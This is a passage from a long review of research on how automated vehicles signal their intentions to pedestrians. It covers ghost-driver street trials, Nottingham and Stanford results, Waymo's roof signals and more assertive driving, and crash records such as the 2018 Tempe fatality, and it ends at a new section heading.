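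*Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that participants understood a vehicle's intentions and predicted its behaviour more easily after an explanation of its signal. By the reasoning above, that could also make them rely on the signal more. Kaleefathullah and colleagues want pedestrians to learn the limits of signals as well, in particular that a signal may be meant for someone else. That is sensible, but pedestrians would have to ignore a light that has been right every time so far, which small children are unlikely to manage.

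De Winter and Dodou suggest personal messages as a possible solution, for instance through augmented-reality glasses, which overlay images on the wearer's view. In the two-lane example, the person on the left could receive "first lane only" and the person on the right "wait". This would require a system that combines both cars' plans, and de Winter and Dodou ask whether a vehicle or a central computer should have the authority to advise people. Personal messages might also increase overreliance, because pedestrians would have less reason to wonder whether a message is meant for them. All the experiments with false signals described here put the signal on the car, so they don't measure how many people would follow a wrong message in their own glasses.

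## Street trials with a hidden driver and with fitted signals

Street trials can show whether laboratory findings hold when pedestrians are at risk of being hit, may be distracted, and have not been told to watch for a particular car. When a Stanford team began such trials in 2015, California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every automated test car, so the team hid the driver.

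### Hiding the driver

Researchers usually hide the driver in a seat costume. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the driver's head. The driver wore black gloves and steered with the bottom of the wheel, so the seat looked empty from the pavement. *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven studies that used such a costume. Other teams tinted the windscreen, covered it with mirror film or drove from the passenger seat.

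A costume that hides the driver makes a car look driverless. A dummy steering wheel, with the real one hidden, simulates level 3 automation because the apparent driver can sleep or read while the car moves.

Researchers usually keep the trial secret until a pedestrian has crossed. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a Cornell Tech team tried telling people about the test, but those people then expected to see something special.

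The method's main weakness is that a person still does the driving. Rothenbücher and colleagues had only anecdotes about how automated cars drive, and they trained their driver to attract attention safely. Such a trial can test how people respond to a seat that looks empty, but not how they respond to the way real software brakes. Trials with real automated cars avoid this problem but may still have a person in the driver's seat. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field study at a crosswalk, the backup driver sat behind a lowered sun visor.

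### What people did in front of an empty seat

The first ghost-driver car was an electric Volkswagen Golf with dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". It drove on three days at two places on the Stanford campus. One was a car park exit that crossed a pavement, where pedestrians had priority. The other was a roundabout busy with cyclists. A coordinator radioed the driver so that the car would arrive just as somebody was about to cross.

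The cameras recorded 67 people, 49 of them at the car park exit. Only two clearly avoided passing in front of the car. Both walked round it on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved forward again after stopping. Other people hesitated at that point, and some searched for a driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians would behave normally in front of a driverless car, and that designers might not need special lights or a robotic face to replace the driver's gaze. They also warned that people on a Silicon Valley campus may know more about automation than most.

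*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a later trial of the same kind, in which everyone crossed in front of the car. In *Sound Decisions*, Moore, Currano and Sirkin (2020) used an earlier run of their study, evidently the same trial, as a baseline. The car drove repeatedly over a campus crosswalk that had no stop sign. It met 72 pedestrians, and the team interviewed 41 of them. The team also coded 155 encounters with ordinary cars at the same crossing for comparison.

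If the car had already stopped when the pedestrian arrived, fewer than 3% of people hesitated, whether or not they could see a driver. When the pedestrian arrived first, 39% hesitated in front of the ghost-driver car and 27% in front of ordinary cars. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was small, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds of hesitating to almost a fourfold increase. Reliably detecting a gap of 12 percentage points would take about 240 pedestrians who arrived first in each group, more than three times the number who met the ghost-driver car.

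Everyone crossed, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the car yielded at a marked crossing, and people nearly always cross in front of a car that has stopped for them. A trial like this cannot show whether people misjudge a driverless car that is not going to stop. Moore acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions* (2019) that the work does not cover all crossing situations.

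### How many noticed the empty seat

In the first Stanford trial, 24 of the 30 people interviewed (80%) had noticed that there was no driver. Berge and colleagues give a range of 80 to 90% across studies of this kind. However, the cars carried conspicuous props, and the 2019 report on the second Stanford trial says that "without the props, it is likely few would have noticed".

Berge and colleagues tested whether cyclists notice a missing driver. Each of 37 cyclists rode four times past a grey Toyota Yaris approaching at about 10 km/h, and the driver wore a seat costume on two of the passes. Afterwards, 30% of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver without being asked. The researchers then explained that the car might be driverless and asked the cyclists to call out whether they saw a driver. They were right 93% of the time. So most of the cyclists could see into this slow car at close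 range if they tried, but most did not mention an empty seat unprompted. Pedestrians might notice more, since cyclists also have to watch the road and keep their balance.

Some people who report an empty seat may have failed to see a driver. Berge and colleagues describe a 2020 trial by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of people correctly said that the car had no driver. When a driver sat in plain view, only 52% noticed, probably because of glare. The 80% in the first Stanford trial may therefore include people who saw only a dark windscreen.

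If many pedestrians don't notice the empty seat, a trial that averages over everyone will understate its effect on those who do. Moore and colleagues partly checked this by comparing people who thought the car was driving itself with people who thought somebody was driving it. The groups did not differ significantly in how safe and comfortable the encounter felt or in how clearly the car showed that it would wait.

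### People who say they would not cross

Lundgren and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a dummy steering wheel. According to AlAdawy and colleagues, many participants in that study said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nobody could confirm having seen them, but most were willing to cross when the apparent driver made eye contact.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people saw. An empty seat in a car labelled as autonomous has an obvious explanation. Somebody dozing or reading at the wheel looks like a dangerous driver. But the larger difference seems to be between asking people and watching them:

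| Source | Kind of evidence | People | Would not, or did not, pass in front of the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 questionnaire | Choice in an imagined scene | about 153 | 12% |
| Nottingham survey | Recollection of a crossing | 43 | 14% |
| Nottingham video | Observed crossing | 520 | 0.8% |
| Stanford, first trial | Observed crossing | 67 | 3% |
| Stanford, second trial | Observed crossing | 72 | 0% |

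In the questionnaire from *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the most common answer for a vehicle without an external signal was to wait until it had stopped and then cross in front of it (41%). Another 5% of respondents said they would cross behind the vehicle after it stopped, and 7% said they would not cross at all.

The Nottingham campus trial reported in *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) shows how a survey can exaggerate a rare reaction. Six of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross said they went behind the car, took another route or changed their mind. The cameras recorded only four of 520 people crossing behind it. Large and colleagues think the other two respondents probably never crossed, so the video did not count them. Much the same people make up 14% of the respondents who had been waiting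 to cross, but about 1% of the 520. The survey was voluntary, and the researchers had approached people whose encounter with the car was particularly noticeable.

Video has the opposite bias, because it can miss people who turn away before they reach the kerb, and it doesn't record unease. Some of the Stanford interviewees who had just walked in front of the car said they hadn't felt very comfortable, or had wanted to make sure it wouldn't hit them. Merat and colleagues found the same difference between people's feelings and their crossing behaviour in a virtual-reality experiment. Statements like those of Lundgren's participants are therefore good evidence that people feel less sure without a driver's acknowledgement, but poor evidence that they would refuse to cross in front of a car that stops.

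### Somebody in the seat who is not watching

A Level 3 car may be harder for pedestrians than one with an empty driver's seat, because they can misread the person at the wheel. Rothenbücher and colleagues anticipated this problem when they proposed a trial with a dummy steering wheel, in which the apparent driver would eat, read or put on make-up.

In Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues' trial, an inattentive driver made no significant difference to when people chose to cross, but Large and colleagues report that some people felt doubtful and some changed their path to go behind the car. Both reactions are reasonable. Unless a car is marked as automated, a pedestrian who sees somebody reading at the wheel should assume that person is driving, because for now that is nearly always true.

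Researchers in Chemnitz and Berlin compared automated, manual and remote driving more directly in July and August 2026, using an automated shuttle on a university campus. According to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, they simulated all three, and the shuttle approached people at different speeds. Participants generally rated the encounters as safe and comfortable. Higher speeds made them feel slightly less safe but made the encounters seem more efficient. The kind of control had no significant effect on their experience.

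These are first results, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the modes were equivalent. Still, unlike in the dummy-wheel trials, even people's opinions did not differ significantly with who was driving. A second study at the same site varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially affected how people perceived the encounter.

### Signals on real vehicles

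De Winter and Dodou name 17 trials of external signals with real vehicles in car parks, indoors, on test tracks or on roads with restricted access, but only five in ordinary traffic. In one of these five, by Cefkin and colleagues (2019), pedestrians often did not notice the light strip on the car.

Shutko and colleagues (2018) also fitted a signal to a car with a hidden driver, and found that people did not glance at the car more often when it had the signal. Pedestrians could still have seen the signal in a glance they were going to make anyway. De Winter and Dodou add that some people mistook the lights for sensors.

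The trial was apparently Ford's, run with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. IBTimes UK reports that a man dressed as a seat drove a Ford van around Arlington, Virginia, until a television journalist discovered him. Thrive Global, a secondhand source, describes the signals in what seems to be the same project. A steady white light on the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, two lights moving from side to side meant that it was yielding, and rapid blinking meant that it was about to move off. The car covered 1,800 miles in 150 hours. A pedestrian who saw it only once would have had to guess what the lights meant.

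In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues designed a signal to show pedestrians what a vehicle will do and tested it with a dummy steering wheel. Berge and colleagues cite this study and the Cefkin trial as evidence that people often miss such features unless they are conspicuous.

The Nottingham trial is the most detailed of the recent ones. A hidden driver took an electric Nissan Leaf round a route with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing place, and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. A second researcher sat in the back, looking like a taxi passenger, and switched the signals. There were three designs:

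- a face on the bonnet that looked around, smiled and displayed the words "I am giving way";
- a picture of a car on the bonnet with the words "giving way", and a moving light above the windscreen;
- only the moving light, which narrowed and blinked like an eye when the car was yielding.

In a fourth condition the car had no signal. The yielding message appeared as the car began to brake.

Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 said they noticed the display before deciding to cross, and 10 said it influenced them. All ten had seen one of the two designs with a panel on the bonnet. When asked what had mattered most in deciding whether to cross, respondents named the car's speed 25 times, its distance 18 times and the display 10 times. Of the 18 people who had seen the moving light on its own, 15 called it unclear.

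The face attracted attention, but it did not make people cross faster:

| | Average time to cross | Average time spent looking at the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face and words | 8.5 s | 2.9 s |
| Picture of a car and words | 8.0 s | 2.3 s |
| No signal | 7.6 s | 1.9 s |

Large and colleagues put the slower crossings down to curiosity, and some people did stop to take photographs. Crowding could also have slowed people. The team recorded about 32 minutes with each design, but 276 pedestrians met the face and only 99 met the car without a signal, so people who saw the face were probably more often in a crowd. Whatever the reason, pedestrians who look longer at the smiling face have less time to watch the rest of the traffic.

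About 12% of the Nottingham pedestrians gestured at the car, mostly to say thank you. That is twice the share that the interACT team observed at the six European crossings without lights, where drivers were visible. Some of the Nottingham pedestrians may have believed that somebody was driving. Only 33 of the 64 survey respondents were sure that the car was driving itself, and another 20 were unsure. Large and colleagues count both groups when they report that the disguise convinced more than 80%.

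People's opinions of fitted signals are more favourable than these observations. When Forke and colleagues (2021) asked people about the signals on a shuttle, 17 called them necessary, 8 helpful and 5 unnecessary. This suggests that people like such signals, but there were only 30 answers, and they don't show whether anyone crossed more safely because of the signals.

An artificial motor sound, which is less conspicuous, may also help. Moore and colleagues repeated their Stanford trial with a loudspeaker under the bonnet playing a motor sound that fell in pitch as the car slowed. The car encountered 84 pedestrians, and the researchers interviewed 43 of them. On a five-point scale, people rated the encounter 0.4 points better than in the silent trial and the car's intention to wait 0.5 points clearer. When asked about the sound, only 27% said it differed from an ordinary car's. Nobody gave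 it as a reason for crossing.

Moore and colleagues suggest that the sound may have worked without people being aware of it. That is possible, because a falling pitch reinforces something pedestrians already attend to. But the silent trial took place earlier, so something else may have changed between the two trials, although the team checked the weather, the season and the day of the week. They also write that the car's intent was clearer the closer it stopped, but the positive coefficient implies the reverse.

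### Why laboratory results are clearer

Tran and colleagues trace the contrast between clear results in virtual reality and mixed results on the road to a 2019 review by Rouchitsas and Alm. The Delft and Munich headset experiment and the Nottingham trial illustrate it well:

| | Delft and Munich | Nottingham |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 28 | 520 on video, 64 surveyed |
| Exposure | about 340 vehicles each | usually a few seconds |
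| Speed | 50 km/h | 20 mph limit (32 km/h) |
| Cars that yielded | one in seven or eight | all of them |
| Main measure | holding a button while crossing felt safe | path, walking time, glances, survey answers |
| Effect of a signal | felt safe about 0.8 s longer | no sign of quicker crossing |

Pedestrians' failure to notice the signal could alone account for much of the gap. Suppose every pedestrian who notices a signal that comes on as braking begins gains the 0.9 seconds measured in the headset experiment. If only 40% notice it in time, as in the Nottingham survey, the average gain is 0.36 seconds. Crossing times at Nottingham typically differed from the average by 1.9 seconds, so a trial would need roughly 440 people in each condition to detect a gain that small. The Nottingham trial recorded 99 people without a signal and 71 and 74 with two of the designs. The comparison is rough because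 feeling safe and walking are different measures, but it suggests that a real benefit could easily go undetected.

The results also depend on the measure. Having people hold a button to show whether they feel safe records every moment of doubt as a car approaches. Recording only whether they cross leaves little room for a signal to improve the result, because nearly everyone eventually crosses in front of a car that stops. The button can also overstate a signal's benefit, since feeling safe sooner saves time only if people then cross sooner.

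Test vehicles drive slowly, so pedestrians have less need of a signal. A car at 10 km/h braking at 1.5 m/s² stops in 1.9 seconds and 2.6 metres, and many pedestrians already take such a low speed to mean the car is yielding. In one experiment covered by *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction*, the signal affected people's walking speed more when they crossed through a 20-metre gap than through a 30-metre one. Street trials cannot safely test tighter gaps, where a signal may matter most.

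Street trials cannot safely include cars that signal they will stop and then drive on, and often cannot safely include cars that do not yield at all. A signal is useful mainly for telling a car that will stop from one that won't, and the Nottingham trial did not include both kinds. A laboratory study can include both, so it can also measure the harm a false signal does.

Participants in the headset experiment also had more practice, with nine yielding cars in a row to learn each signal. Most pedestrians in a street trial are seeing a car without a driver for the first time, and its novelty distracts many of them. The airport trial by Monzel and colleagues (2021) lasted three and a half months, much longer than most. It involved 102 vehicles and 197 staff, who could have got used to the signals in a way that passers-by cannot.

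Laboratory studies probably overestimate how much a signal would affect pedestrians on a street today, because their participants are watching for the signal and have learned what it means. The street trials are too small, and their conditions too mild, to show that signals have no effect. They give firmer evidence that people readily cross in front of a slow car with no visible driver once it has clearly yielded. Testing whether signals affect pedestrians would take ordinary traffic speeds, months of exposure and several hundred crossings for each design. Commercial robotaxis already provide the speeds and the exposure, but their operators choose the signals.

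## Driverless fleets in service: signals, observed behaviour and crash records

Ford's hidden-driver trial in Virginia covered 1,800 miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Anyone can hail its cars in more than ten American cities. Pedestrians there encounter cars with empty driver's seats at ordinary speeds, often enough to get used to them, which hardly any street trial has managed. But no one systematically records how those pedestrians respond. Most public accounts come from the companies, journalists and crash investigators, so they describe many incidents but rarely count how often pedestrians behave in a given way.

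### What Waymo's cars show

According to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), Ford's test cars had a screen at the top of the windscreen that blinked in various ways, and robotaxis from the start-up Drive.ai showed English text on their sides in Dallas. Uber was exploring lights, sounds and possibly a projection, while Waymo had fitted no such equipment.

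Since then Waymo has added signals one at a time, mostly on the rooftop LED dome of its Jaguars. Tran and colleagues trace the sequence. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* and Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describe the symbols.

| Signal | Addressed to | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier on the roof, such as initials (2020) | The waiting rider | This is your car |
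| High-pitched melody | Riders with low vision | The car is here |
| Picture of a rider getting in or out (2023) | Cyclists and others going past | A door may open |
| Shifting grey and white rectangles | Pedestrians in front | The car is yielding |
| Yellow pedestrian symbol | Drivers behind | Somebody is crossing |
| Reversing beeps (2025) | Anyone behind | The car is backing up |

Of Waymo's signals, only the rectangles show a person waiting to cross what the car will do. TechSpot reports that Waymo classes its signals as "tertiary" communication, which suggests that the company ranks them behind the car's movement and ordinary lights.

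Dey and colleagues list white and yellow among the colours a new signal should avoid. But nobody is likely to mistake moving shapes on a roof for headlamps or indicators, so the list may be stricter than it needs to be.

People have to learn what the rectangles mean. Someone who crosses in front of Waymo cars every week gets the practice that participants got in the Delft and Munich experiment, provided they look at the roof. They may not, since pedestrians in the street trial by Cefkin and colleagues often overlooked the car's light strip. De Winter and Dodou report that most of those interviewed thought they would pay more attention once they were used to it.

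The door symbol is easier to justify than the yielding signal, because a parked car's movement cannot show that someone inside is about to open a door. Waymo, citing San Francisco's transport agency, says that opening a door into a cyclist's path is the second most common type of collision causing injury or death (presumably among collisions that involve cyclists). The car also warns the rider, by sound and on a screen, when a cyclist is approaching. This warning probably matters more than the one on the roof, because the rider can wait before opening the door.

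Waymo now has to carry these signals over to other vehicles. About 300 of its newer Ojai robotaxis were in commercial service when it opened them to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). In July 2026 it was also testing a Hyundai. People who have learned to look for a symbol on a Jaguar's roof can apply that to the other vehicles only if the same symbol appears in a similar place.

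### Other companies

Most other fleets show pedestrians less. Tran and colleagues found that Baidu and Pony.ai, which run robotaxis in China, rely mainly on their cars' movements and have no publicly documented external signals in wide use. Zoox, an American company, uses coloured lights and familiar indicators. WeRide uses an ordinary horn in line with local traffic culture. Two earlier operators, Drive.ai and the French shuttle maker Navya, went further and experimented with text, symbols and emoji. Drive.ai also tried to design a more polite-sounding horn.

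Mercedes-Benz obtained approval in 2023 for turquoise automation marker lamps in California and Nevada. The lamps were for its level 3 system, which the new S-Class no longer has, so few pedestrians are likely to see them soon.

Tesla plans to add customers' own cars to its robotaxi fleet. A lamp would matter more on these cars because they lack the roof dome that makes a Waymo recognisable from a distance.

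### Signalling with the car's own movement

Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design and customer research, told Michigan Public (2024) that one of the company's cars might "nudge a little bit forward" to show drivers or pedestrians that it is about to turn.

The nudge is easy to see at close range. A car 1.8 m wide and 5 m away fills about 20.4 degrees of a pedestrian's view, and about 21.7 degrees after it creeps forward 30 cm. That change is about six times as large as the difference a full second of braking made in the earlier example of a car 40 m away. Its meaning is less clear. In the first Stanford trial, the only two people who walked round the car did so on the day when it moved forward again after stopping. A nudge that Waymo intends as notice of a turn may look like impatience or a fault to somebody on the crosswalk.

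Waymo has also changed how its cars make multi-point turns when emergency vehicles block a street, after seeing how people reacted. First responders found it more reassuring when the car began by reversing instead of driving forward (Waymo, 2023). Reversing first shows people nearby that the car is leaving, much as braking early shows a pedestrian that it will stop.

### More assertive cars

For years Waymo's cars were known for being excessively polite, but Bindley (2025) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that this has changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

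Most of Bindley's examples concern other vehicles, such as two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel or one setting off out of turn at a four-way stop. The only evidence about pedestrians is the account of Marc Schreiber, who was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when it started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Surprised, he guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming.

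The manoeuvre was probably safe for him. If the car had stopped 2 m short of his path and pulled away at 1.5 m/s², it would have reached his path after 1.6 seconds, and by then he would have walked another 2.3 m. Human drivers often do the same. But the manoeuvre leaves little room for a person who drops something and turns back, and anyone following him across would have had to stop. Waiting until he had crossed one more lane would have delayed the car by about two and a half seconds.

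The change fits, but doesn't confirm, the game-of-chicken theory, in which a vehicle that always gives way gets stuck behind pedestrians who know it will. Ludwick gave busy streets as his reason, and nobody Bindley quotes describes pedestrians stepping out to take advantage of the cars.

For pedestrians, how the driving style changes may matter as much as the direction of the change. Human drivers in a city become more or less patient individually and over years, but a software update can quickly change every car in a fleet without changing how the cars look. A pedestrian who learned in 2024 that Waymos wait until everybody has reached the kerb would learn that this has changed only by being surprised, as Schreiber was. Pedestrians could come to rely on a considerate driving style, as participants in the Leeds simulator came to rely on a light strip.

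### A marked crosswalk in San Francisco

Complaints that Waymos fail to give way came before the reports of assertive driving. In December 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarised a Washington Post article by Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past when he tried to use a marked crosswalk on his street. He would step onto the painted stripes, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop.

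Fowler's repeated tests are better evidence than a single anecdote, but they come from one person at one crosswalk. To interpret a dozen failures, we would need to know whether they came from fifteen attempts or a hundred, and how often human drivers fail on the same street. Human drivers often do badly too, as in the American crosswalk study that Uttley and colleagues cite.

Fowler's way of testing may also have contributed. He waited for the car to show what it would do, while its software had to predict what he would do. A person who steps out and then stands still looks like somebody letting the car go first. A human driver might resolve this by making eye contact, or the pedestrian could raise a hand, which made drivers in the same American study much more likely to yield. One person with a camera could start to test whether a raised hand works as well on a Waymo.

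None of the six signals in the table means "not stopping", so a pedestrian has to infer that from the car's steady speed and the absence of the rectangles that signal yielding. But the car may not have started to yield yet, or the pedestrian may be too far away to see the display.

### Standoffs, police and gestures

The opposite failure occurs when everybody waits. Duffy's *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles* mentions Waymos that have stopped traffic by getting into standoffs. When two human drivers both hesitate, one usually waves the other through, but a driverless car has no driver to do this and often has no passengers either. Streetsblog USA's *Robot Cars*, a collection of news and commentary, includes a 2026 article on a study that found that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis do.

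Police officers and crossing guards rely heavily on gestures. Digital Trends describes a video Waymo released years ago of a prototype at an intersection in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had failed. The car stopped in the right place and identified a police officer directing traffic in the middle. Waymo chose which drive to publish and sped up the footage, so the video shows that the system could recognise an officer but not how reliably. Duffy reports that a Waymo drove its passengers straight through an armed police standoff. Waymo's response has included online training for first responders, so they have to do some of the adapting.

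Remote staff can speak through the car when software and gestures fail. In September 2025 two police officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. As one of them approached, an operator apologised through a speaker and promised to look into it. According to Bindley, police could not ticket a driverless car at the time, though the law was about to change. Waymo also plays recorded messages outside its cars to explain what they will do next, such as taking another route. Unlike a light, speech can give a reason, but it takes several seconds and carries only a short distance, so it suits a blocked street better than a crossing.

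A person gesturing to a driverless car gets no sign that it has understood. Experiments suggest that such a sign would help. De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual-reality test by Epke and colleagues in which a simulated car answered a pedestrian's gesture with the words "I SEE YOU". People stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the gesture had worked. In another experiment, by Colley and colleagues, a car replied "Thank you" when a pedestrian waved it on and "You're welcome" when thanked. Pedestrians then trusted it more and felt safer. A crossing guard, who must stop several lanes with two hands, would benefit more from such a reply than an ordinary pedestrian does. However, the car would have to reply only when it had recognised the gesture, since a guard who sees a false acknowledgement will turn away and send children across.

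### Horns and beeps

Sound is the clearest example of how a signal affects people outside the laboratory, because bystanders cannot avoid hearing it. Waymos sound the horn when another vehicle reverses towards them. At a San Francisco car park where Waymo kept its cars overnight, the cars honked at each other as they manoeuvred, setting off chain reactions that woke the neighbours. Waymo announced a software update, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*.

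The honking rule made sense for one robotaxi among human drivers, who brake when they hear a horn, but it failed when the other vehicles followed the same rule. Researchers have tested most external signals on one car at a time, so they would miss problems that arise when several cars signal at once, including visual ones. For example, if six robotaxis waiting at one crosswalk all showed moving rectangles on their roofs, a pedestrian would have to check six displays instead of one.

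Reversing beeps caused a similar complaint in Santa Monica. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots* reports that Waymo, in consultation with federal regulators, made the beeps quieter inside its depots after months of protests from people living near a charging depot. The beeps that federal rules require on public streets stayed the same. A pedestrian behind a reversing car may not be looking at it, and a blind pedestrian cannot see it, so sound is the right choice there despite the noise.

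### Crashes in which the person had seen the car

Crash records can show whether misreading a vehicle's intent leads to injuries, and the most useful study concerns human drivers. *Causation mechanisms in car-to-vulnerable road user crashes* (Habibovic and Davidsson, 2012) uses files from SafetyNet, a European project that investigated 995 crashes in depth and coded their causes by a common method. It covers the 56 crashes in which a car hit a pedestrian (20 cases) or a cyclist (36 cases) at an intersection.

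According to de Winter and Dodou, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation in 36 of the 56 crashes. (The number of cyclists is also 36, by coincidence.) Some believed that the driver had seen them and would adjust, and others mistimed their crossing. Habibovic and Davidsson themselves give the share who saw the car as 70%. The remaining 30% had not seen it because something blocked the view. The 36 of 56 crashes come to only 64%. Leaving out about five crashes for lack of information would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

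Habibovic and Davidsson conclude that helping people to understand the situation is even more important than helping them to see the car. Their example is a pedestrian wondering whether the driver means to slow down and, if so, whether it is to let them cross. De Winter and Dodou cite the study to argue for external signals.

Signals could have prevented at most these 36 crashes, and probably far fewer. A yielding light does not help a pedestrian who mistimes a crossing in front of a car that was never going to stop. When a pedestrian wrongly believes that the driver has seen them, the driver has no intention to display. Habibovic's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing real-world data to promote development of active safety systems* (2012), found that car drivers commonly had not seen the pedestrian or cyclist. An automated vehicle that detects people reliably would slow down, making the pedestrian's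 belief true without a light. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge this, naming better detection as one possible solution and an early signal of the car's turning intentions as the other.

Signals might still prevent some of these crashes. If people came to expect a light whenever a car had detected them, they could hesitate when they didn't see one. That would work only on streets where nearly every vehicle had the light, and it would leave pedestrians to protect themselves when a car failed to detect them.

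### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with an automated vehicle. Tran and colleagues open their review of external signals with this crash to illustrate the stakes, though they attribute it to technical and procedural causes.

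The preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, show that the crash had little to do with communicating intent. The car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when its sensors detected Herzberg 115 m away, about 6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It determined that the car needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the impact, when she was 25 m away.

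At 115 m the car could have stopped by braking at 1.6 m/s², as gently as a careful driver does when approaching a red light. At 25 m it would have had to brake at 7.4 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. That person was looking down, and the system was not designed to alert them.

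No yielding signal would have come on, because the car was not yielding. According to the investigators, Herzberg did not look towards the car, so she could not have seen that it was keeping a steady speed either. Only a horn might have reached her, and 6 seconds was ample time to stop or hurry clear. But a vehicle can warn only people it has recognised as being in danger, and the software had not determined that she was in its path.

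### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, California's motor vehicle department withdrew the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, Streetsblog USA reports. A car with a human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path, so she had no chance to read any signal from it. The robotaxi dragged her when it moved off again with her underneath, which was another failure of detection and planning.

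After a crash, bystanders need to know whether a driverless car is about to move. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* tells people involved that the car may keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop, and that a light on the roof dome shows that the system has detected the collision. This is useful to another driver who might think the robotaxi is fleeing. It would offer little protection to somebody trapped under a car, because the light does not show whether the system has located everybody.

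These two cases cannot show how often misread intent contributes to crashes with automated vehicles. They became famous because the machine failed badly. A crash in which a pedestrian misread a cautious robotaxi and was bruised would attract much less attention. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to the US road safety regulator, which gives a broader list. But those reports are largely coded fields and a short company narrative, and they do not record what the pedestrian thought the car would do. The SafetyNet investigators looked for that kind of explanation, so their method would suit robotaxi crashes well.

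### What the fleet totals can show

Waymo compares its crashes in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance there. Up to June 2026, it reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, regardless of who was at fault. This implies about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones, with an actual crash every 1.5 million miles. The reduction was 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% for those involving cyclists.

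The company analysed its own data and had to choose the human benchmark, the hardest part of such a comparison. It publishes the data and method so outsiders can check them, and the reduction would still be large even if the benchmark were substantially wrong. Chance is also unlikely to explain much of the reduction. If the pedestrian figure rested on only ten crashes, against 143 expected, ordinary random variation would put the true reduction between about 87% and 97%.

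There is no sign that Waymo's more assertive driving has caused its cars to hit more pedestrians. An earlier comparison, which Waymo's *Advocacy meets innovation* summarises, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark. If that benchmark stayed about the same per mile, the reduction over the following 213 million miles was about 93%. More than half of all the miles came after December 2025, when a spokeswoman gave Bindley a total of 100 million, and the cars had already become bolder by then. Injury crash counts would not include people who jumped back, gave up their right of way or stopped using a crosswalk, though.

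These records don't show whether the roof signals help. The reduction could come from wide-angle sensors, constant attention, moderate speeds or early braking, and Waymo has no comparable fleet without the display. Crashes are too rare for even a proper trial to settle the question. Suppose Waymo switched the yielding signal off in half its cars, and this doubled their rate of pedestrian injuries. From a baseline of ten such crashes per 270 million miles, it would take about 1.2 billion miles to detect the difference reliably, and the trial would depend on letting people get hurt.

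Crossing times would give an answer far sooner. Going by the Nottingham figures, a trial would need roughly 440 pedestrians with a signal and 440 without to detect a gain of about a third of a second. If each of the 300 Ojai vehicles gave way to three people a day, the fleet would meet that many in one day, at ordinary speeds and among people who have seen such cars before. The cars' sensors already track when each pedestrian sets off. Outside researchers could run a slower version with a camera at a crosswalk that many robotaxis use, but only the company can switch the signal off.

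## What people say they want, and pedestrians the studies often miss

Researchers can use cameras to time how long people take to step out in front of a robotaxi, but they have to ask people what they wanted to know and whether they have given up crossing there. The answers are a poor guide to what people will do at the kerb, and most researchers have asked people without disabilities.

### Three cities with driverless shuttles

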